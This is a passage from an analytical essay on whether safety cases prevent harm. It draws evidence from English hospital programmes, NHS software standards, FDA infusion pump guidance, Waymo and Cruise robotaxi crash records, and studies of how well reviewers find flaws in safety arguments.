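| Controls chosen | 7 | 2–40 | 11 |

The teams found hazards they had not known about. One participant, who had worked at the same hospital for years, was surprised to learn what colleagues actually did. Teams could often fix problems such as poor communication or confusion over who was responsible for a task, but every team also found problems it could not fix, such as too few staff.

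This is decent evidence for the first way a safety case might prevent accidents, by uncovering unknown hazards. It is less clear how much the safety case itself contributed, because participants particularly valued mapping the pathway, which a hospital can do without writing a safety case.

The arguments were much weaker than the lists of hazards. None of the 13 documents supported a clear safety claim with a strong argument, and none explicitly discussed whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Some teams only listed what they had done during the project. The teams were clinicians learning an unfamiliar method alongside their normal work, so trained safety engineers might have done better.

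One team reported 99 ways its pathway could fail, called the pathway's reliability unacceptable and said it needed a radical redesign. The report failed as a safety case because it argued that the system was unsafe, but a hospital board could learn a lot from it. It was the opposite of the Nimrod safety case, whose writers had assumed that the aircraft was safe. Other teams were more guarded about the remaining risks. In one meeting, according to the researchers' notes, staff discussed problems that they did not write down because they thought them impossible to change.

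### How senior leaders reacted

Some leaders welcomed the safety cases. One said that an unsafe system would always become a priority, whatever the cost pressures. Others could not see what a safety case added to the risk register, a hospital's existing list of known risks.

The hardest problem was deciding what to do about serious risks that the hospital could not afford to fix. Even the board could not fix some of these, because that would take more staff across the health service or computer systems that work together across organisations. For the rest, leaders had to choose between fixing a hazard that a team had found by analysis and fixing one that had already hurt somebody. One leader compared this to councils that wait for a death before they pay for a pedestrian crossing.

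Past harm is a poor basis for ranking risks. Suppose 10,000 patients a year go through a pathway, and a hazard seriously harms one in 20,000 of them. The hospital would average one such injury every two years, but about 61% of years would pass without any. A leader who looked only at last year's incidents would usually miss this hazard, even if it was worse than others on the hospital's list of risks.

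Leaders had a better objection, which was that only a few of a hospital's hundreds of pathways had safety cases. A hospital's board has a legal duty to act on risks that staff reveal to it, so money might go to whichever pathway a team had studied, while worse risks elsewhere got none. One leader feared "a spurious diversion of money to a wheel that has been made very squeaky". This problem is harder to notice than time spent on paperwork, because the money does buy a real improvement, though possibly not the one most needed. Writing a safety case for every pathway would not help much, because nobody would read hundreds of them.

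Another leader worried about how journalists would report on a document listing a hospital's dangers. Such safety cases are useful because they are candid, which also makes them embarrassing.

### Did patients come to less harm?

Nobody knows whether the safety cases made care safer. Liberati and colleagues say that poor data limited their ability to judge. *A mixed-methods study of challenges experienced by clinical teams in measuring improvement* (Woodcock, Liberati and Dixon-Woods, 2019) explains what went wrong with the data.

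The teams chose their own 67 measures, and the researchers could independently analyse the data for 49. The measures the researchers describe mostly tracked how staff delivered care, for example whether a patient's medicines were correct 24 hours after admission. One hospital aimed to reduce unplanned readmissions among people aged 75 or over, a result that matters directly to patients. It found that its readmission rates were wrong, had to clean up the data, and never clearly described how it would detect a change.

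Other problems were more basic. One team recorded the time of a diagnostic test but not the date, so a wait of 4 hours looked the same as a wait of 28. Another reported a rise from about 75% to nearly 90% on one of its measures without any statistical analysis.

Several teams also lacked proper baseline data because, once they had found serious hazards, they wanted to fix them straight away rather than first measure how bad things were. A team that used the method well could therefore end up with less evidence that it had worked.

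One hospital's experience shows how simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. The hospital wanted more surgical patients to reach the operating theatre with a completed care plan. It abandoned its planned change because of uncertainty over a computer contract, but the share of patients with a completed plan still rose from 65% to 78%. If the hospital had made the change, it would probably have credited the change with the rise.

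In the second phase, two hospitals set out to explore the safety case approach itself, one for surgery and one as a way of giving assurance. Both projects stalled after the teams looked for hazards. Neither team put controls in place or collected data on improvement.

The full report of the first evaluation may contain somewhat more, but the Health Foundation offers it only on request. The foundation's *Safer Clinical Systems programme* page lists "quantitative estimates of change over time" among the parts of the evaluation. Given the problems with the teams' data, the report is unlikely to contain a reliable estimate of harm prevented.

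### Proving safety or exposing risk

Sujan and colleagues reviewed safety cases in six other industries. In 2016 they advised hospitals to use safety cases, at least at first, to set out their current risks rather than to try to prove to a regulator that those risks were acceptable.

Their main reason was that British healthcare had no shared idea of acceptable risk. An oil company and its regulator both know that the test for a precaution is whether it is reasonably practicable, even when they disagree about the answer. Hospital teams mostly decided for themselves which risks to reduce and by how much. The health service also had several regulators with different approaches, and few people in hospitals or regulators had experience of judging safety arguments. Sujan and colleagues feared that a safety case could therefore become one more document that hospitals produced for regulators instead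 of thinking about risk.

The 13 safety cases fit this advice well, since the teams described risks fairly well but argued poorly that they had dealt with them. But the two pieces of work are not fully independent. Sujan worked at Warwick, where the programme began, and the Health Foundation funded the review, the programme and its evaluation.

The argument for involving a regulator is that describing a risk does not reduce it. Liberati and colleagues suggest that leaders may have felt less pressure to act because no regulator was waiting for an answer. A hospital board could read about 99 ways to fail without having to act on any of them, whereas offshore, HSE's questions led companies to replace mooring lines and protect escape routes.

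On the other hand, the team that listed those 99 failures might have written something very different if a regulator could have punished the hospital for them. Sujan and colleagues wanted regulators to promise that hospitals would not suffer for being candid. The strongest sanction, stopping a service from operating, is also harder to use in medicine. When a regulator refuses to let an oil rig operate, the owner loses money, but closing an emergency department could harm more patients than the hazard does.

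The disagreement depends on whether hospital leaders would act without being forced to, and whether staff would stay honest if leaders were forced to act. Evidence from the programme is mixed on the first question and cannot settle the second. One possible compromise is for a regulator to penalise hospitals for hiding known risks or ignoring cheap fixes, but not for having the risks.

### Health software in England

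Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, software used in care in England must meet two standards that require safety cases. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to assess the product's risks and write a clinical safety case. DCB0160 requires each organisation that uses the product to do the same for its own setting. The second standard makes sense because an otherwise safe prescribing program can become dangerous if a hospital connects it to the wrong patient records.

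In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to ask 239 National Health Service (NHS) organisations how many products they used and how many had safety cases. Of these, 178 gave a total, which came to 14,747 deployments. (A product in use at ten hospitals counts as ten deployments.) Fewer organisations answered the questions about safety cases:

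| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both the manufacturer's and the user's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| User's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different organisations answered each question.)

The headline claim that more than 10,000 deployments have no safety case is an extrapolation. Organisations reported 5,982, and the researchers assumed that the rest of the sample was similar. Two of the researchers earn money from clinical safety services, so they have an interest in hospitals taking the standards more seriously. But actual compliance could easily be worse than reported. Some hospital trusts reported only three products while one reported 1,115, and a trust that counts only its main record systems will tend to look more compliant. The survey also did not check the quality of the safety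 cases, and the researchers know of some that were barely edited templates or copies from another organisation.

These figures show how little a legal duty can achieve when nobody enforces it. No central body checks compliance with the NHS standards. Offshore operators needed HSE's acceptance to keep working, and every installation had submitted a safety case by the deadline. The figures don't show whether safety cases make software safer.

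Hospitals also have few clinical safety officers, the clinicians who oversee the assessments. The average trust has the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers, who typically have had 9 to 12 hours of training, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a press release on the researchers' August 2026 follow-up paper. The average trust in the survey reported 107 deployments, or about 80 for each full-time officer. The follow-up paper recommends that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, enforce the standards.

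Many of the products are old, and a council of clinical safety officers has argued that software that has run for years without trouble is probably lower risk. That is reasonable up to a point, but people made the same argument about the Nimrod, and software can have faults that nobody has noticed. Oskrochi and colleagues describe one in the national breast screening system that affected 122,000 women and went undetected from 2009 to 2018, although we can't assume that a safety case would have found it.

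Because compliance is poor, the same product is in use at some hospitals that have a local safety case and others that don't. Researchers could therefore compare incidents involving identical software, which was never possible under offshore regulation. But careful hospitals may be more likely both to write a safety case and to report incidents, which would bias the comparison. Trusts could make a fairer comparison using their backlog of old systems. They cannot assess thousands at once, so after dealing with any that look urgent, they could choose at random which of the rest to assess first, then compare faults in those systems with faults in the ones still waiting.

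### Infusion pumps in the United States

Sujan and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009. The problems included software errors, failed alarms, dead batteries and doses that were too large or too small. FDA (2014) concluded that manufacturers could correct many of the design faults while checking and testing their designs.

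FDA asked manufacturers to submit a safety assurance case with each new or modified pump, first in draft guidance in April 2010 and then in final guidance in December 2014. This was a recommendation, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. But FDA has to clear a pump before the company can sell it, so manufacturers have a strong reason to supply what the agency asks for.

The FDA guidance lists dozens of hazards, including a keypad that registers a single press twice. A nurse who means to set the pump to 5 millilitres an hour could then set it to 55. In the safety case, the manufacturer might claim that the pump cannot deliver a dose entered this way, and argue that the software ignores a second signal arriving too soon and that the nurse must confirm the rate. The evidence would be tests of the finished keypad and of nurses using it. FDA also recommends a separate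 argument that the list of hazards is complete, which addresses the weakness that mattered at Buncefield.

FDA reviewers compare manufacturers' safety arguments with reports about pumps already in use. This check is valuable because a manufacturer may claim that a failure is very rare when hospitals report it every week. A similar comparison would have shown that the Nimrod's safety case underestimated the likelihood of fuel leaks.

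FDA tried safety cases on 30 infusion pump submissions between 2010 and 2012. Its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* page reports that the agency cleared more pumps and companies withdrew fewer applications. Companies took longer to answer FDA's questions, while the agency's review time did not change significantly. These results concern the approval process and do not show whether companies designed better pumps or just explained the same pumps better.

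FDA wanted its guidance to reduce recalls and adverse events, but its page on the initiative gives no before-and-after figures for either. Sujan and colleagues noted in 2016 that FDA had published no update on incident rates. Even with such figures, the effect of safety cases would be hard to separate from that of the rest of the initiative. From November 2011, for example, FDA inspected all 20 registered manufacturers, and it says its inspection findings have since improved.

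The raw counts are no substitute. FDA's *TPLC* database shows these reports for general-purpose infusion pumps:

| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 199,342 |
| 2022 | 888,020 |
| 2023 | 165,838 |
| 2024 | 57,730 |
| 2025 | 53,488 |

Reports fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025, more than seven years after the final guidance, but pumps almost certainly did not become 94% safer. The totals probably depend heavily on how companies find and report minor damage, since more than half of all reports since 2021 mention a crack and about half record no symptoms in the patient.

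The database also lists 90 recalls between early 2021 and spring 2026, 46 of them in the most serious class. Serious faults still reach hospitals, but we can't say whether they have become rarer without a comparable count from before 2010. Some of the recalled pumps may also be older designs that FDA cleared without a safety case. FDA probably knows which designs had one, so it could compare recalls and injuries for pumps with and without safety cases, adjusting for their age and the number in use.

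### A trial that hospitals could run

Hospital researchers have already run controlled studies of similar programmes. One, described in the Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011), compared nine English hospitals in an earlier safety programme with nine matched hospitals outside it. Staff in both groups became much better at measuring patients' vital signs. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals*, a paper on the same study, suggests that national policies and growing professional agreement were probably improving care everywhere. It adds that the conclusion could have been different without the comparison group.

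A trial of safety cases could use something common, such as prescribing errors. Suppose 10% of prescriptions contain an error, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two error rates, the number of prescriptions to check in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. A busy hospital could produce that many in a day or two, compared with the 157 years that a trial of major accidents might take.

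This is too optimistic, because prescriptions from the same hospital tend to be similar. If researchers check m prescriptions at each hospital, and the correlation between them is ρ, they need to multiply the required number of prescriptions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 prescriptions per hospital and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is about 6. The trial would then need about 26 hospitals in each group, which is feasible in a country with 187 NHS provider trusts.

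Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 10% to 8%, would require about 190 hospitals in each group, roughly twice as many as there are trusts. Researchers could reduce that number by comparing each hospital with its own earlier record.

The trial should avoid the programme's mistakes. Outside researchers should choose the same measure for every hospital and collect the baseline before anybody starts looking for hazards. The comparison hospitals should get the same money and staff time for another safety method, such as mapping the pathway and fixing the problems they find. Otherwise a good result might only mean that extra staff time reduces errors.

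The trial could show whether writing the safety argument leads people to find and fix more problems than the same effort spent another way, which no study in any of these industries has yet measured. Fewer prescribing errors would not prove that safety cases prevent rare disasters, or even that they reduce patient deaths, since staff catch many errors before they do harm.

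## Self-driving cars: safety cases alongside crash data

Hospitals that used safety cases had poor data on harm, but the data on self-driving cars are much better. American companies must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, also publishes its mileage. Waymo writes safety cases too, so its record is a good test of how much we can learn about safety cases from crash data. It often updates the AI software that drives its cars, as developers do with language models.

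### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case that is built from claims and covers nearly everything relevant to safety, including foreseeable misuse and deliberate damage to sensors. It gives long lists of prompts, which are topics the writers have to consider, but does not set a maximum crash rate. According to Underwriters Laboratories, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, led the drafting and wanted a method flexible enough for technology that changes quickly.

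The scope statement of UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (ANSI/UL 4600) describes the standard's requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence, while the developer's own experts judge the technical substance. The developer doesn't have to publish the case, and the assessor's report covers how well the case meets the standard, not the case's contents.

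This arrangement could catch a missing topic, but it is less able to catch a false number, such as the estimate of fuel leaks on the Nimrod, which would have been traceable.

### Waymo's safety case and its audit

Waymo researchers Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues explain in *Building a credible case for safety* that the top claim in the company's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo says on its safety data page that it breaks this down into hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. It sets acceptance criteria and tests each new software release against them. One test compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a sober human driver who is looking at the danger, a higher standard than the average driver.

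In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff, and confirmed that Waymo's processes followed both ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and an industry guide to assessing safety cases. The announcement does not mention UL 4600.

The audit is some evidence that Waymo's safety case is more than paperwork, because the auditors checked whether staff followed the policies. But the audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case, and Waymo does not say that the auditors retested the evidence or judged whether the cars were safe.

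### How often Waymo's cars crash

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), came from Waymo's own researchers and covered 56.7 million miles. The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that has been submitted to a journal. It compared Waymo with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

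Waymo had to report even tiny scrapes, while people often don't report more serious crashes. The IIHS researchers therefore read the description of each Waymo incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles, which they compared with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles driven by humans. The comparison excluded freeways.

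| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
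| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco, so its total weights the cities differently from the human total. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is still 67% fewer.

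Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Compared with the human benchmark, it reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure implies three crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with 15 compared with an expected 404.

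### Objections to the comparison

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the human rate at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.7. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure has no such allowance and covers a wider region that includes Oakland. But even a comparison that mixes the two sources to Waymo's disadvantage favours Waymo. Counting every alleged injury, however minor, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes per million miles across all its cities, which is 55% below the IIHS human rate of 1.49.

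The IIHS coding is subjective and relies on descriptions written by the companies. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to code similar reports and found that the descriptions often left out facts recorded elsewhere on the form, such as an airbag deployment. Teoh and colleagues excluded 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. Waymo's crash rate would match that of human drivers if 128 of these (42%) should have been counted. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the excluded incidents. If the same share of Waymo's excluded incidents should have been counted, its crash rate would still be about 40% lower than that of human drivers.

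Other objections come from Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*:

- Waymo has driven mostly on slow city streets. The IIHS study excludes freeways but not fast main roads, so this could explain part of the gap.
- Many of the cars are empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody in it. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone. They can't explain Waymo's fall in airbag deployments, because the airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.
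- Remote staff sometimes help the cars, and outsiders don't know how often.
- Waymo keeps changing its software. Koopman says companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update.

The last objection matters most for safety cases. Waymo pools crash data from all its releases, so its record is an average over past versions, while a safety case has to show that the next version is safe.

Nobody yet knows whether Waymo prevents deaths. Zipper quotes a researcher who calculated that Waymo's two fatal crashes in 127 million miles were a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. The difference could be random, because at the average rate we would expect 1.6 deaths over that distance, with a 47% chance of at least two. The IIHS data give a better benchmark because they count every vehicle in a fatal crash. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in one fatal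 crash about every 45 million miles, so we would expect 2.8 in the distance Waymo drove, compared with its actual two.

If Waymo halved that rate, it would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the reduction. Koopman gives similar estimates of two billion miles in Zipper's article and one billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

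### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. It said its fix had reached the whole fleet by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency began asking on 6 November 2026 whether the fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents came after the fix was in place. The fix did not fully solve the problem, but it may still have reduced incidents per mile, because Waymo was driving far more miles by then.

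In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had separately driven into closed construction zones and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo issued two software recalls to address how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, but another report gives 3,871.

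Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus or closed-lane incidents, so these precursor events would not appear in its injury statistics. A car that passes a stopped school bus 50 times has a serious fault even if it never hits a child. The freeway incidents also happened on roads that both comparisons exclude. The low crash rate and the recalls are therefore compatible, because Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets and still have specific faults that its safety case should have caught.

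### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made the same kind of argument as Waymo. In 2023 it said that its driverless cars, in their first million miles, had fewer than half as many collisions as human ride-hail drivers.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

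Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the outside investigations that Cruise commissioned to analyse a crash in which one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. The car dragged her while pulling over, a safety feature meant to get it out of traffic after a problem. Koopman's shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), explains that the software lost track of the pedestrian after the first impact. It did not detect her under the car, although her legs were partly visible to a camera. The car could have waited for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to move.

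Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. This assumption is easy to leave unstated, like the open isolation valve in the ammonia example, and a good safety case might well have exposed it. Cruise's crash statistics could not have exposed it. If a crash like this happens once in ten million miles, a company that has driven one million miles has a 90% chance of never having had one.

Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer the information to regulators. The investigators blamed poor leadership and an "'us versus them' mentality" towards regulators, among other things. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

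In any safety case regime, the regulator depends on the company to report evidence against its own case. A company that hides the worst part of a crash could also leave unfavorable test results out of a safety case.

### Separating the safety case from the company

Waymo's safety case may not explain why its results differed from Cruise's, because the two companies also had different software, engineers and managers. As with software standards, careful managers could produce both a thorough safety case and a safe car. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects to treating Waymo and Cruise as one category when judging whether robotaxis are safe. That objection is right, but separating the companies makes each one a single observation.

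Waymo describes its crash data as validating its safety case after deployment. The data support the claim that the releases Waymo approved were safe on average. But the crash record would look the same if engineers had made every release safe before review and managers had then approved each safety case without reading it.

Comparing more companies would help only a little. Independent reviewers could grade each company's safety case before deployment, without knowing whose it was, and researchers could then check whether better grades predicted fewer crashes on similar roads. Every company would have to publish its mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, so such comparisons are possible.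 But with four companies, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, and even if the match weren't chance, careful management could explain both the better grades and the fewer crashes.

Comparing software releases from one company is more promising because the management stays the same. Waymo could choose half its releases at random for an extra review, in which outsiders look for flaws in the safety case before release. No release would get less scrutiny than it does now. If the extra review halved injury crashes from 0.67 per million miles, detecting the difference would take 47 expected crashes in the group without it, as in the calculation for oil platforms. That requires about 70 million miles per group, or 140 million in total. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. Detecting a 20% reduction would take over a billion miles in total.

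The real study would need to run longer, because all the miles driven on one release share the same faults. Fixes would also carry over into later releases, including those that got no extra review, making the effect of the extra review look smaller than it was.

A cheaper study would avoid the carry-over problem. Before each safety case review, Waymo would save a copy of the software that its engineers wanted to release. People outside the review would then run the saved copy and the version that came out of the review through the same simulated situations, such as school buses, closed lanes and a pedestrian under the car. They would also check whether ordinary testing had already found each fault. This would measure what the review changed. It would miss faults that engineers fixed earlier because they expected a review, and hazards that nobody thought to simulate.

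## Can reviewers find the flaws in a safety argument?

A regulator's power to refuse a safety case does little good if its staff can't tell a sound argument from a bad one. This ability is easier to study than major accidents, which are rare, because people review safety arguments every day. A researcher could test it with a few dozen volunteers and a suitable document, but very few have done so.

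### Does arguing for safety bias people?

Leveson's main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias in the engineers who write them. Hawkins notes that Haddon-Cave made a similar finding after the loss of the Nimrod. Leveson has also suggested that the bias spreads to the regulator. In the email discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised her view, which is that the regulator starts to think like the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as their adversary.

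If only the writers of a safety case are biased, an independent reviewer can correct for that. But adding reviewers will help much less if reading a one-sided document biases them too.

Wilkinson accepts that safety case writers may be biased, and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) agree that competent, diligent outsiders are a good defence, but point out that they are usually involved only occasionally and mostly towards the end. Outside review has a mixed record. HSE's questions led some offshore companies to change their equipment, but the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off reports it had not read.

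Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked in the same email discussion why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who check designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from it. A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that had presented the same arguments for the same equipment both in safety cases and under another kind of certification, and saw no difference in how the assessors worked. These points count against the view that safety cases are worse than other kinds of certification, but they don't show that assessors are unbiased, because both groups could have the same bias. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, call the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult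 or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

Rae and Rob Alexander, one of the York researchers, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that make people more confident without giving them much information about how safe the system is. One way to spot such an activity is to ask in advance what result would change anyone's mind. The bench test of the ammonia plant's relief valve could have gone badly, so a pass is evidence that the valve works. Nobody learns anything about safety from a meeting that will end in a signature whatever the reports contain, although everyone may leave it reassured.

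### Fallacies in three real safety cases

The best direct evidence on reviewers comes from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. These covered flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing Europe's airspace as a single system. Two of the researchers read each argument separately and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, then agreed which of their comments were right.

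| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 9 pages, diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 22 pages, text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 2 pages, diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| **All three** | | **27** | **26** | **8** | **45** |

(The table leaves out one comment on the waste store that the reviewers later agreed was mistaken.)

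Some of the flaws were basic. The aircraft separation case claimed that the design of the flight crews' training was valid and gave four reasons, but three were only that parts of the training had been specified. The airspace case argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was, but did not cover what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another.

The reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 flaws, partly because the aircraft separation case used the same bad inference 15 times. Reviewer B marked every instance, while reviewer A marked the first few and then ignored the rest. But even with that inference counted as a single flaw, the reviewers agreed on only 5 of 31.

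Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a pond by comparing two catches, and we can use the same method to guess how many flaws both reviewers missed. With the repeated inference counted once, A found 24 flaws and B found 12. B found 5 of A's 24, or about 21%. If B also found 21% of all the flaws, the total would be 12 / 0.21, or about 58, and the two reviewers would together have found about half of them.

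This estimate is very rough. It assumes that every flaw was equally easy to find, but both reviewers probably caught the obvious ones, which would make the estimate too low. It also assumes that both reviewers were looking for the same things, but Reviewer A knew more about logic and found a wider variety of flaws, which could make the estimate too high.

The study has other limits. The reviewers expected to find fallacies, so they may have had a confirmation bias of their own. Two of the three safety cases were preliminary. A bad argument doesn't mean the system is dangerous, and Greenwell and colleagues didn't try to judge whether the three systems were. Still, the study is a good reason not to rely on a single reviewer.

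In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon reviewed 20 papers that proposed writing arguments in formal logic so that software could catch these errors, and found no substantial evidence in any of them that this helps. Greenwell and colleagues found no kind of flaw that a computer could detect from the structure of the argument alone. In Graydon's example of what a computer would miss, a logic program is given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. It concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river, because it does not detect that "bank" has two meanings.

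### Diagrams or prose?

Many engineers draw safety arguments as boxes joined by arrows, usually in a format called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *LLMs as Judges* (2025) argues that prose arguments suffer from ambiguity and too many cross-references, and that diagrams solve these problems. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners, four of whom said that diagrams were easy to understand. But in a follow-up survey, participants rated the difficulty of navigating large safety cases, especially in diagrams, as the most serious challenge.

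Apparently, no published experiment has compared how many flaws reviewers find in the same safety argument when it is presented as a diagram and as prose. The waste store case was in prose and had by far the fewest flaws, but it also had different authors and a different subject, so we can't draw conclusions from it about prose in general.

The nearest experiments come from computer security. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) gave one group graphical notes about risks and another group the same kind of notes in words. Both groups understood them equally well, but the group with graphical notes spent 23% less time on each task. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi cite experiments in which master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams made of icons, so whether graphics help probably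 depends on the type of diagram.

These experiments measured how well people understood the material they were shown. A reviewer also has to notice what is missing from an argument, and a neat diagram could make that harder by looking complete.

### How practitioners decide whether to trust an argument

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or other assurance cases. The most common ways of gaining confidence in an argument were review by colleagues, listing reasons it might be wrong, and comparing it with a checklist. Most preferred qualitative judgement to numerical scores. They complained that formal assessment methods meant extra work, came with poor guidance, gave subjective results and might not be trustworthy.

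The researchers drew their sample from their own contacts, so other industries or companies may work differently. If the sample is typical, engineers mostly rely on review by colleagues. Nobody has properly measured how many flaws these reviews miss.

The interviews by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people writing a safety case find some flaws before any reviewer sees it. One safety analyst described realising while writing, "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" A writer who asked this about the ammonia vessel might well have thought of the isolation valve. However, only three of the nine participants mentioned this benefit. The researchers had invited 45 people, so those who agreed to talk may also have been unusually keen on safety cases. Participants worried that manufacturers could leave out awkward topics because of confirmation bias or a conflict of interest.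 They recommended involving outside reviewers and starting the safety case early in the project.

### Putting a number on confidence

When reviewers disagree, an analyst may try to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves by scoring each piece of evidence and using a formula to combine the scores into one figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which link probabilities. Six used theories that track belief and uncertainty separately, and one used a weighted average.

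They first tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. For nine of the 12 methods, they found a case where it didn't. They found no such case for the other three because two came with no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example was a poor basis for building a counterexample.

The simplest failure involves a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. Their example argues that a system is safe because hazards A and B have been eliminated. This is a good argument only if A and B are the only serious hazards, so one of the inputs is the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed this input and left the others alone:

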